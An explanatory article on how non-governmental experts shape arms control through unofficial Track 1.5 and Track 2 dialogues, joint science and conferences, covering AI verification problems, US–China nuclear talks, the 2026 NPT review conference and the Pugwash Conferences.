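# Non-governmental experts in arms control: conferences, unofficial dialogues and joint science on AI

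## What is non-governmental expert engagement, and why does arms control need it for AI?

Non-governmental expert engagement in arms control is the work that people outside government do to help states limit weapons and lower the risk of war. Most of them are academics, company researchers, or retired diplomats and officers. They meet counterparts from other countries in private, advise the organisations that run treaties, and test inspection methods together. They cannot sign treaties or order inspections, so they have an effect only when officials take up their ideas or findings. The practice dates back at least to 1957, when the Pugwash Conferences began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. More recently, the work has expanded to artificial intelligence, and experts now also hold conferences with the companies that build it.

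### Arms control, verification and confidence-building

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes arms control as diplomacy that restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons in order to make conflict less likely. Even enemies can both gain from removing a weapon that makes a crisis more dangerous. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

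Verification means checking, by agreed technical or inspection methods, that each party keeps its commitments. This was difficult under the INF Treaty because the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, looked like the SS-25, which it allowed. The two carried different warheads, so specialists could build a detector that distinguished them by their neutron emissions, with little disruption to the forces under inspection.

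A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting the rival's weapons. For instance, Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas traces the spread of the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to notify one another of major military activities. Governments with opposed views on autonomous weapons have since endorsed such measures for AI, though some also want a binding treaty and others are content with the measures alone. Puscas works at the United Nations' disarmament research institute, whose AI programme receives funds from nine governments and Microsoft. She found that multilateral talks had barely addressed what a confidence-building measure for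 AI would consist of in practice.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks. The U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* describes Track 1 as official, government-to-government diplomacy through formal channels. A conference at which states review a treaty is a Track 1 event. Track 2, a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined in 1981, refers to unofficial talks on policy between non-governmental experts, often including retired officials. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization started this way and became official before they ended. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, usually in a personal capacity. A practitioner writing for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, reports that some officials dealing with the Middle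 East have joined such talks because the region's crises had left their governments short of ideas.

On paper, Track 1.5 meetings include serving officials and Track 2 meetings do not, but people use the labels loosely. USIP reserves Track 2 for meetings with no government participation, while Tracci (2019), in *Outsourcing Diplomacy*, includes government representatives who act unofficially. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, which organises such meetings, gives a single description for both tracks in *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*. Peter Jones's book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes participants ranging from people with no tie to official life, through outsiders very close to their governments, to officials acting in a "private capacity".

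Meetings in the middle of that range are the hardest to classify. In *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*, the physicist Klaus Gottstein recalls how his work changed when he became science attaché at the West German embassy in Washington. At his research institute he had settled matters with his colleagues, but at the embassy the ambassador signed his reports and might change the wording, and the government in Bonn decided who else would read them. A scholar who needs her government's permission to attend a meeting abroad is somewhere between those two positions. She holds no office, but her government can tell her beforehand what to say, question her when she returns, and refuse her next request. If everyone at the table is in her position, the meeting is formally Track 2 because no official is present, yet what people say may be close to what their governments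 want said. Some scholars therefore extend the term Track 1.5 to meetings where non-officials attend under something like instructions.

Such dependence may also make a participant more useful. USIP's experts, who have worked on both kinds of talks, think the talks work best with some connection to the formal policy process. A government that vets its scholars probably also reads their reports. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the label alone how freely people spoke or whether anyone in power was listening.

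Dialogue is only part of the field. Expert engagement on AI and arms control takes four main forms:

| Form | Who attends | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice to treaty bodies | Scientists whom the treaty organisation appoints | Reviews of new technology, with recommendations | The organisation's leadership and member states |
| Joint science | Scientists from several countries, or laboratories that a treaty body commissions | Test results, measurement methods, inspection tools | Negotiators, inspectors and treaty bodies |
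| Conferences with AI companies | Company researchers, academics, weapons experts, some officials | Principles, statements, shared accounts of risk | Companies, governments and the public |
| Dialogues between rival powers | Academics and retired officials or officers from each side, sometimes serving officials | Private exchanges, proposals, agreed terms | Officials at home, mostly through briefings and memos |

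The working group on AI at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which reported in March 2026, belongs in the top row. Some institutions do several of these jobs. Gottstein's example is the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government and also promotes contact with experts abroad.

He says scientists are used to complicated evidence, can think in decades because they do not face re-election, and in many cases already know colleagues in the other country. But he thinks they often have too little access to political life, and that their technical solutions sometimes ignore human and political obstacles. He based this on his own experience rather than a systematic comparison, though the weaknesses he describes are a fair warning for AI researchers who are new to diplomacy.

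### Why AI is hard to limit

Missile treaties depend on the fact that a missile is an object. Negotiators can define it, satellites can photograph its launcher, and inspectors can visit the site. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI fits this tradition poorly because its most important effects may appear in the systems it changes. The danger depends less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it is allowed to shape. (All three work with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which runs a conference series on AI and weapons of mass destruction, so they have an interest in showing that existing forums fall short.)

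The Pentagon's JADC2 strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services, for example, relies on AI to make sense of incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems a state uses to watch over its nuclear weapons and to order and carry out their release. A program that filters warnings could change how a commander reads a crisis without any change in the number of warheads, even though this is a long way from letting software decide on a launch.

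Shaw and colleagues draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who have tried to explain more generally why some technologies are hard to bring under arms control. They look at two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell, the closer inspectors must get to rule out cheating. The second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, an inspector who comes to check one thing will learn about many others, so the host state will want to keep the inspector out. When both problems occur together, any inspection thorough enough to catch a violation would reveal more than states will accept.

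Nuclear technology has only one of the two problems. An enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. But the plant is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and a visit reveals little about either, which helps explain why states accepted international inspections. Anti-satellite weapons had both problems. In the talks of the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the US Space Shuttle to count as a banned system. The Americans refused, and struggled to devise a way for Moscow to verify that the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections would expose too much about American space activities. The two governments reached no agreement on anti-satellite weapons, although they had signed a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979.

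Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies and found that agreements failed to emerge for almost all those that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish. They expect AI to join that group. The finding deserves weight, but the researchers classified the historical cases themselves and deliberately set aside the balance of power and domestic politics, which also affect whether states sign treaties. They also suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions is a rule of this type. However, rivals may discover a violation only after the damage is done, and because states keep their launch procedures secret, they might never discover it.

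The technical means of checking are also missing. The neutron detector worked because it measured a physical quantity that experts on both sides could confirm for themselves. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Private firms hold much of the relevant knowledge. Fujimoto and Benz draw on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who argue that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while companies are driving AI, and that AI moves so fast that the technology may have changed before negotiators finish. Kissinger and Allison also contrast the heavy infrastructure behind nuclear weapons with AI, which is digital. That contrast holds better for copying a finished model than for training a new one, since training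 the most capable models takes very large data centres. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, often discover what a system can do before regulators do, and they decide whether and how to release it. Diplomats will therefore usually have to ask someone outside government whether a proposed limit makes technical sense.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research. They work at a US national laboratory, and their paper argues for this position without testing it, but there is a gap in verification tools and scientists are the people who could fill it. Experts cannot make a state willing to open its military software to a rival, which is half of the difficulty if Vaynman and Volpe are right.

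### The official setting in 2026

Official arms control was badly placed to take up AI. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. That left no legally binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon states on the size or deployment of their arsenals, according to a conference working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective verification mechanism.

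The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and states with nuclear weapons to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties held a review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, as AP reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

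The draft had mentioned AI for most of those four weeks. Many states supported a call to keep nuclear weapons under human control at all times, and several wanted the text to go further on AI in nuclear command and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. The second revision still contained the call for human control and sought to reduce the risks of AI. On 21 May, the conference president circulated a third revision that contained neither. Elbahtimy (2026), who compared the drafts in *One Day To Go*, found a single reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in their place. The United Nations' summary, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), confirms that the fourth and last version kept that phrase. The call for a successor to New START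 also disappeared from the text.

It is uncertain who wanted the AI wording removed. InDepthNews, in a strongly opinionated article, names Russia as the only country that opposed the wording in earlier drafts. The United Nations' summary names no country, and Elbahtimy says only that the deletion would ease the objections of states reluctant to accept constraints on military AI.

However, the wording on AI was already gone when the president gave up on consensus, so AI did not cause the conference to collapse. He said a very important reason for the impasse was a clause stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States had insisted on language faulting Iran and that Iran had refused it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). A less divided conference might therefore have adopted a document, but one without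 specific wording on AI.

Governments discuss AI elsewhere, at the AI safety summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and at a separate series on responsible military use. Shaw and colleagues object that nuclear and biological weapons tend to get little attention on such broad agendas. The demand for human control came up again in December 2026, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons addressed it to all nuclear-armed states. The nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted the meeting, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

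## How can unofficial talks change what governments do?

Outside experts need officials to act on their ideas, so their influence depends on getting ideas and information from unofficial meetings to the people who decide policy. Practitioners call this "transfer."

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* offers a detailed model of how unofficial talks might influence governments. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that guides entrepreneurs' donations, has supported several US–China dialogues, including some on AI. The report's author complains that advocates of Track 2 often speak of "building trust" without explaining how trust changes what a state does. In the model, a government is a collection of offices where analysts judge threats, planners draw up options, and leaders choose among them. Ideas and people move between these offices and the outside world, so a dialogue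 could change an analyst's estimate, give a planner a proposal, or train someone who later takes a government post. The author presents these as possible routes and does not claim to have proved that they work.

### From a meeting to a policy

The idea of regular US–China talks about nuclear weapons has twice passed from unofficial meetings to governments, with different results. In 2002 Bates Gill, then at a Washington think tank, held an informal roundtable on nuclear issues in Beijing. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reports that he and other participants found it so rewarding that they began lobbying in Washington for a regular dialogue. The George W. Bush administration wanted more contact between the two militaries and a clearer view of China's plans, and the Pentagon agreed to pay. Between 2004 and 2019 it spent about $5 million on 22 Track 1.5 meetings, half in Beijing and half in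 Hawaii.

The idea predated the roundtable. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to start it. In 2000, a study group recommended deeper talks in a report that Roberts co-wrote. The roundtable probably added a format that Beijing could accept and some evidence that Chinese experts would discuss the subject.

American participants then pressed for official talks. The two defence ministries held one seminar on nuclear issues in April 2008, but a dispute over US arms sales to Taiwan delayed the next session and the effort never recovered. Chinese experts had long resisted official talks, arguing that a country with a small arsenal needs secrecy to deter attack. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) reports that after Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in 2013, several of them said they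 would recommend such talks to their government. Santoro runs the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii that organised much of the dialogue. Some of the experts may have made that recommendation, but no official with enough authority took it up, and Beijing continued to refuse.

Other ideas fail earlier. In the first rounds of the same dialogue, Chinese participants mostly delivered prepared talking points, and the two sides used the same words to mean different things. For example, Chinese experts avoided the word "deterrence" because to them it suggested blackmail, so they would not say, as an American naturally would, that China was modernising its arsenal to strengthen deterrence. The two sides had to agree on definitions first, and it took several years before they could discuss proposals in depth.

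Participants may also understand a proposal and still reject it. *Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye, 2007), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examined unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. According to RAND's summary, some participants left with a worse opinion of the other side than before.

Even when all the participants like an idea, someone still has to take it to their governments. Kaye found that South Asia had no established way of passing ideas to officials beyond informal contacts. Retired officials have an advantage because they know people in government. One participant in a US–China dialogue on AI and biology told a reporter that people like him could brief their old colleagues over a beer. A professor without such contacts might write an excellent memo that no official reads. In the Middle East, where supporting cooperation with an enemy can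 be dangerous, some participants preferred not to publicise their discussions at all.

The official who receives the idea may be busy or may distrust outsiders, especially foreign ones. In one of Kaye's cases, Indian policymakers who had attended unofficial workshops repackaged a proposal from participants outside the region as an Indian initiative. This would have made it easier to support at home, but such repackaging can also make an idea's origin hard to trace. Even a sympathetic official can lose the argument inside the government. Intelligence services in India and Pakistan opposed confidence-building measures that would have required more openness about military budgets and doctrine.

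Governments have adopted some measures that unofficial groups discussed first. India and Pakistan, for example, now notify each other of ballistic missile flight tests. This does not prove that the groups caused the agreement, since two nuclear-armed neighbours had their own reasons to want it. Kaye concluded that such dialogues rarely change policy dramatically and that any notable influence is likely to take a long time.

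### Information and the security dilemma

The most common argument for unofficial talks starts from the security dilemma, which Founders Pledge traces to the political scientist John Herz. A state that feels insecure builds up its forces. Its rival cannot be sure that the build-up is defensive, so it feels less secure and arms in turn. Both end up in more danger even if neither meant any harm. Better information about the other side's intentions and abilities could slow this spiral if the fear is at least partly mistaken. If the rival is planning an attack, accurate information should increase the fear.

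AI could make such mistakes more likely. Because software is hard to check from outside, governments may overestimate what a rival's systems can do. They may also misread the rival's motives. Founders Pledge points out that some techniques for making AI models safer also make them more useful, so a rival could mistake a government's safety programme for an attempt to get ahead.

The report cites as a warning the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew enormously after the United States had renounced such weapons. Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet Union, recalled a belief that the American renunciation was a trick and that defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland concealed an offensive programme. Founders Pledge suggests that exchanges between experts might have corrected this belief. A few conferences might well have failed to do so, however, since Alibek also wrote that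 "there could be no doubt" of secret American work even if Soviet intelligence found no concrete evidence of it.

The US–China nuclear dialogue is a more modest example. China has a no-first-use policy, a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In Roberts's volume, Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes that after several rounds the American team stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine, though it still doubted that the pledge would hold in extreme circumstances. This is a Chinese participant's account of what the Americans believed. Roberts notes in the same volume that the US government had begun to question how far no-first-use still guided China's military planning. The dialogue may have persuaded the American participants without settling the question for their government, which was also watching China's arsenal grow.

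### What an assurance is worth

At a later round of these talks in Shanghai, Chinese delegates offered assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to a Reuters report cited by Founders Pledge. But the Pentagon's assessment is that China would consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule, The Express Tribune reported. Analysts therefore have to judge how much weight to give the delegates' assurances.

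This example and its numbers are invented. State A believes there is a 30% chance that its rival, State B, plans to let an AI system authorise the use of nuclear weapons. At an unofficial meeting, B's delegates deny it. If there were no such plan, A would put the chance of a denial at 98%. If there were a plan, A would still put it at 90%, because the delegates would have orders to deny the plan or would not know about it.

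Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, compares the two ways in which A could have come to hear a denial:

- B has a plan and its delegates deny it: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27
- B has no plan and its delegates deny it: 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686

The revised probability of a plan is the first figure divided by the sum of both, 0.27 / 0.956, or about 28%, which is close to the probability before the denial.

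Suppose instead that B's engineers describe how their launch system works, in enough technical detail for A's experts to check the account against what they already know. A thinks B would disclose this with probability 0.7 if it had no plan but only 0.2 if it had one. Starting again from 30%, the probability that B has a plan and discloses is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the probability that it has no plan and discloses is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. After the disclosure, the probability of a plan therefore falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.49), or about 11%.

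Evidence that is hard and risky to fake changes beliefs more than assurances do. The disclosure has more effect than the denial because an innocent state is three and a half times as likely as a guilty one to make it, while both are almost equally likely to deny. A guilty state can easily issue a denial, but to fake the disclosure, B would have to invent a system that specialists found convincing and risk being caught.

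By the same arithmetic, if A asks for the disclosure and B refuses, A's estimate rises from 30% to about 53%, even though B may have refused only because armies keep secrets. A state that relies on secrecy for its safety will therefore find it hard to reassure anyone. Real analysts will also disagree about the probabilities, and even a truthful account of software may be out of date after the next update.

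### Trust in people and trust in information

Suppose that A's delegate has known her counterpart from B for ten years and is certain that he would never lie to her. If his government would never have told him about the plan, his denial still gives A no information, because he would deny the plan in good faith whether or not it existed. A's estimate should then stay at 30%.

Personal trust concerns the speaker's intentions, whereas trust in information also depends on whether the speaker is in a position to know. Analysts can trust information without trusting the person who gives it. For example, they can check a distrusted delegate's statements about a large AI project against what they know of his country's purchases of computing hardware. They can also learn by observing who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the others listen to the AI safety scientist. These observations can lower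 trust as well as raise it, and Founders Pledge counts a justified loss of trust as useful.

Personal trust still matters because it affects what people are willing to say. Yao attributes better discussions partly to nearly the same group meeting twice a year. Some participants speak openly even though both sides usually expect them to brief their governments afterwards. One American participant welcomed the presence of people collecting information for Beijing, because their reports would deliver his message faster.

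Founders Pledge offers a likely explanation. Formal sessions are easy to monitor, so participants use them to state the official position and show that they have done their duty. Conversations over dinner or at the bar are harder to monitor, and each person can choose what to report and how to describe it. Someone can pass on a colleague's doubts about a policy without naming the colleague. Privacy also protects participants from the public. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people can be more candid when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. Confidentiality in these talks is meant to let a government hear more than its counterpart would say officially.

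### Work that officials lack the time or expertise to do

Founders Pledge also suggests that unofficial experts can provide a "diplomatic subsidy", an idea borrowed from research on lobbying. Some political scientists argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and drafts that the legislators have no time to produce. Unofficial experts similarly have time for problems that are important but not urgent, and they may know more about the technology than anyone in the foreign ministry. They can also meet people whom officials cannot be seen talking to.

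Much of this work is mundane, such as defining terms. A committee of the US National Academies spent years working with Chinese counterparts on a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2008. A dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing has tried to do the same for AI terms such as "autonomy". If negotiators ever discuss a limit on autonomous weapons, they will at least have a record of where the two sides' definitions differ.

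Like lobbying, expert help is useful mainly to a government that already wants a result but lacks the means to reach it. Santoro's dialogue had the support of glossaries and years of expert discussion, but Beijing still did not want official talks. The experts who happen to attend may also promote their own favoured solution over others that colleagues in their field would prefer.

Experts can also alert officials to a danger they have not yet noticed. The Founders Pledge report considers this the strongest mechanism, because one meeting can reach several governments, including closed ones where foreign donors cannot easily fund policy research. A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Meetings can also shame the less prepared side into action. If one delegation keeps bringing long studies of AI misuse and the other brings nothing, the second may start its own research. The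 report also suggests that ideas may spread quickly in a centralised state such as China once they reach its leaders, as some historians believe happened with the Pugwash scientists in the Soviet Union, but it calls the comparison between the two systems very uncertain. The argument also depends on ideas reaching those leaders, and in a centralised state a single refusal from them can stop an idea from going further.

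### Testing an idea unofficially

Governments also use unofficial talks to test ideas, which diplomats call floating a trial balloon. If an official proposes something to a rival and is refused, the official suffers a small public defeat, and the next proposal may be harder to make. If a retired general raises the same idea at a private conference, nobody has formally proposed or refused anything.

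Direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. American officials then took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military dialogue when they met in California in 2023.

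This is stronger evidence than most, because Beran was the official using the channel, not an organiser claiming to have influenced officials. She does have an interest in promoting such dialogues, as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs them. Her account shows that the White House used unofficial talks, but not whether the military dialogue would have resumed without them. The two presidents were preparing to meet anyway, and the formal channels used for the negotiation were evidently working.

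In this case, the idea began inside a government, unofficial participants presented it to the other side, and the government learned how the other side might respond. This works only if the listeners suspect that the proposal has some official support, because otherwise they will not bother to report it. They must also be close enough to their own government for their reaction to indicate how it might respond. If a professor proposes an idea on her own initiative, another professor may welcome it without either government learning anything about the other's position.

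### Participants who later enter government

Participants in unofficial talks sometimes become officials. Roberts attended most of the US–China nuclear meetings, and from 2009 to 2013 he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy. While he was there, the Obama administration published a nuclear strategy that put new emphasis on stable nuclear relations with China. It is unclear how much the dialogue contributed to this, because Roberts had worked on Chinese nuclear policy since at least 2000, before the dialogue began, and many other people shaped the document. In RAND's example from South Asia, a prominent Pakistani general took part in several unofficial dialogues, published a book favourable to cooperative security, and later became ambassador to the United States.

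This mechanism requires participants with a realistic chance of holding office, and organisers can only guess who they are. RAND advises organisers to consider inviting people hostile to the process, since some of them may one day be in charge. People who understand both AI and China are scarce in Western governments, so a few well-chosen participants could matter more on this subject than on most. The experts are also useful to leaders who never hire them. In Roberts's review of the dialogue, Chinese participants especially emphasised the value to their leadership of having specialists who could explain a new American policy.

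### When official talks break off

Unofficial meetings can continue after governments stop talking, and they can preserve knowledge from one administration to the next. If a new president has no interest in negotiating with a rival, officials from the previous administration can continue the discussions in an unofficial dialogue, so that a later government does not have to start from nothing.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* (2026) describes an unofficial dialogue that the organisation helps to run. American and Chinese experts have met several times since 2018 to discuss how to keep nuclear material and facilities secure. In July 2026 they met at a training centre near Beijing that the two governments had built together when relations were better. The participants discussed AI and agreed that humans must stay involved wherever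 nuclear facilities use it to make decisions.

The dialogue about the two countries' nuclear arsenals was less durable. From 2018 China sent less senior participants, and the Chinese organisers postponed that year's Beijing meeting in protest at American sanctions. The Pentagon withdrew its funding in 2019, partly because the meetings had not led to official talks. The Chinese participants blamed the Trump administration's combative approach. Yao adds that visas became harder to get and that several Chinese participants were harassed at US airports. Experts eventually met again in Shanghai to discuss nuclear weapons in detail. Founders Pledge lists $200,000 for the organisers' dialogues among the grants it has made or advised on.

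The two cases differ in subject as well as funding. Neither government wants terrorists to obtain nuclear material, but the size of China's arsenal divides them. To continue, talks therefore seem to need a topic that both governments still want discussed and funding that lasts when relations worsen. According to RAND's summary of Kaye, unofficial channels may be hardest to arrange when states need them most. Santoro observes that even the long-standing networks between American and Russian specialists did not prevent or limit the collapse of relations between their countries.

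### Messages in a crisis

In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker, then at the Pentagon, told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials were so worried that they sent signals through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The warnings reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used the official defence telephone line to tell their counterparts that no attack was coming. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart, General Li, that they had known each other for five years and that he would call before any attack.

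If this is accurate, people in unofficial talks helped to calm a dangerous misunderstanding between two nuclear powers. But the evidence that the dialogues led to the telephone call comes from one anonymous source, interviewed by a funder of such dialogues. American intelligence might have detected the same fears independently, and the Pentagon might have called anyway. Even if the account is true, the unofficial participants only raised the alarm. Serving officers gave the reassurance over an official line, and Milley appealed to an acquaintance of his own.

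There is no time to build such a channel during a crisis, so the participants must already know one another. At least one of them must be able to reach a senior official within hours or days, and that official must believe the message is not a ruse. Founders Pledge imagines a similar use for AI. If one state suspected a rival of preparing an unsafe training run for an extremely powerful system, its scientists could ask colleagues in the other country what was going on. This would work only if those colleagues knew the answer and could give it without being punished. Both conditions would be hard to meet for a secret military project.

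## What did the Pugwash Conferences achieve in the Cold War?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are the standard example of unofficial talks that changed what governments did. Supporters mainly credit them with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. In the case of the 1963 treaty, the Soviet leader took up an idea from a Pugwash meeting, but the negotiators left it out of the final text. In the case of the 1972 treaty, American scientists almost certainly changed the minds of some Soviet colleagues, but it is much harder to show that this changed the Soviet government's decision.

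### Who came and how the meetings worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was much larger than its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat in waters that were supposed to be safe, and one of the crew died. The next year the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed a manifesto warning that the new weapon put the future of humanity in doubt. They asked scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger.

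*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes a July 1957 meeting of 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton lent his estate and paid for the meeting. The scientists came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and they agreed on three aims: to influence governments, to keep scientists in touch with one another, and to educate the public.

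A small committee, at first of British, American and Soviet scientists, ran the organisation between conferences and chose the topics, places and participants. It also sent the proceedings to heads of state. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, was its secretary general from 1959 to 1973. The committee soon broke with Eaton because many Americans considered his anti-war activities pro-Soviet. During the 1960s, the science academy of the host country paid for each conference. By 1967 there were 22 national groups, which followed nuclear developments at home and reported to the committee.

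Soviet participants could reach their leaders because many of them held senior posts in Soviet science, and the leadership respected the men who ran the Academy of Sciences. But the Soviet government decided who could attend, and in the early years it tried to dictate what participants said. They had to stay close enough to official policy to keep their places while convincing Western colleagues that they wanted real compromises. The government's control had weakened by the mid-1960s, but it still monitored the discussions, and this monitoring may have carried Western arguments to Moscow.

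Some American participants were also well connected. Jerome Wiesner attended the 1960 conference in Moscow shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser. But in 1961 a Senate subcommittee published a report that called Pugwash a communist front. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista dismisses that label as a smear in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020).

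The large conferences were poorly suited to detailed work on weapons. At the Moscow meeting, participants suggested a smaller US–Soviet study group on arms control. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that scientists needed a smaller forum like this to have a political effect. People who credit "Pugwash" with influence often mean the conferences together with the Doty group and the private visits that grew out of them.

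National academies later set up their own channel. The US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee (CISAC) first met a Soviet Academy group in Moscow in June 1981, and the two groups had met eight times by April 1986. They discussed subjects such as weapons in space and the limits of the 1972 treaty. To encourage frankness, they issued no joint statements, but the Americans kept their government fully informed, according to Gottstein (2011), in *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future*.

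CISAC also wanted a European partner. In 1986 it invited 11 European scientists to Washington, and the president of the American academy then asked Germany's Max Planck Society to help organise a permanent European group. The Royal Society in London and the French Academy of Sciences responded evasively, saying they had no mandate for political questions. Only the Italian academy, at the urging of the physicist Edoardo Amaldi, quickly set up a working group on the American model. Its workshop in Rome in June 1988 became the first Amaldi Conference, and 18 had been held by 2010.

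Participants in the Amaldi Conferences come as delegates of their academies, whereas Pugwash invites individuals. The main purpose of the Amaldi Conferences is to keep scientists well informed about weapons of mass destruction, so that parliaments and the media can consult experts outside government. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, do not credit the series with any treaty and say it could be more effective. Their judgement is credible because Gottstein helped to found the conferences and missed only one of the first 18.

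### The test ban and the black boxes

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests. Explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect from abroad, but an underground explosion produces seismic waves that can look like those of a small earthquake, and the instruments of the time could not always tell them apart. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as a cover for spying. At one stage it offered to allow three a year, but it later withdrew the offer, and the United States wanted several times as many.

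At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed that each country accept sealed, automatic seismic stations on its territory, soon called "black boxes". A nearby station can detect weaker tremors than a distant one, so the stations would leave fewer events unexplained and fewer reasons for on-site inspections. The seal would show whether the host had tampered with the instruments. An international body would collect and check the recordings, and no foreigners would have to live at the stations.

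Three months later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. He thought this would be enough because he understood that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections. Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

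In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up trying to ban underground nuclear tests. The treaty they signed that August bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It provides for neither black boxes (sealed, automatic seismic stations) nor inspections, because each country could detect violations from outside the others' territory.

Wiesner and Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, both credited Pugwash for its part in this episode. Their government positions make their accounts more credible than an organiser's, although Wiesner had been a participant himself. The timing also suggests that the idea moved quickly from London to the Kremlin. But the black boxes were meant to make a complete ban possible, and the governments did not agree on one. At most, the proposal showed that Moscow would consider allowing foreign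 instruments on its territory. Scientists took up that possibility again in 1986, when they monitored a Soviet test site.

Pugwash may have helped less directly. It was one of the first places where scientists from both blocs shared data on fallout, and Kraft and colleagues argue that this added to knowledge of the danger. The 1963 treaty banned the kinds of test that spread most fallout. Yet the public had been worried about fallout since the Castle Bravo test, three years before the first conference. Other private citizens were involved, including the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the treaty.

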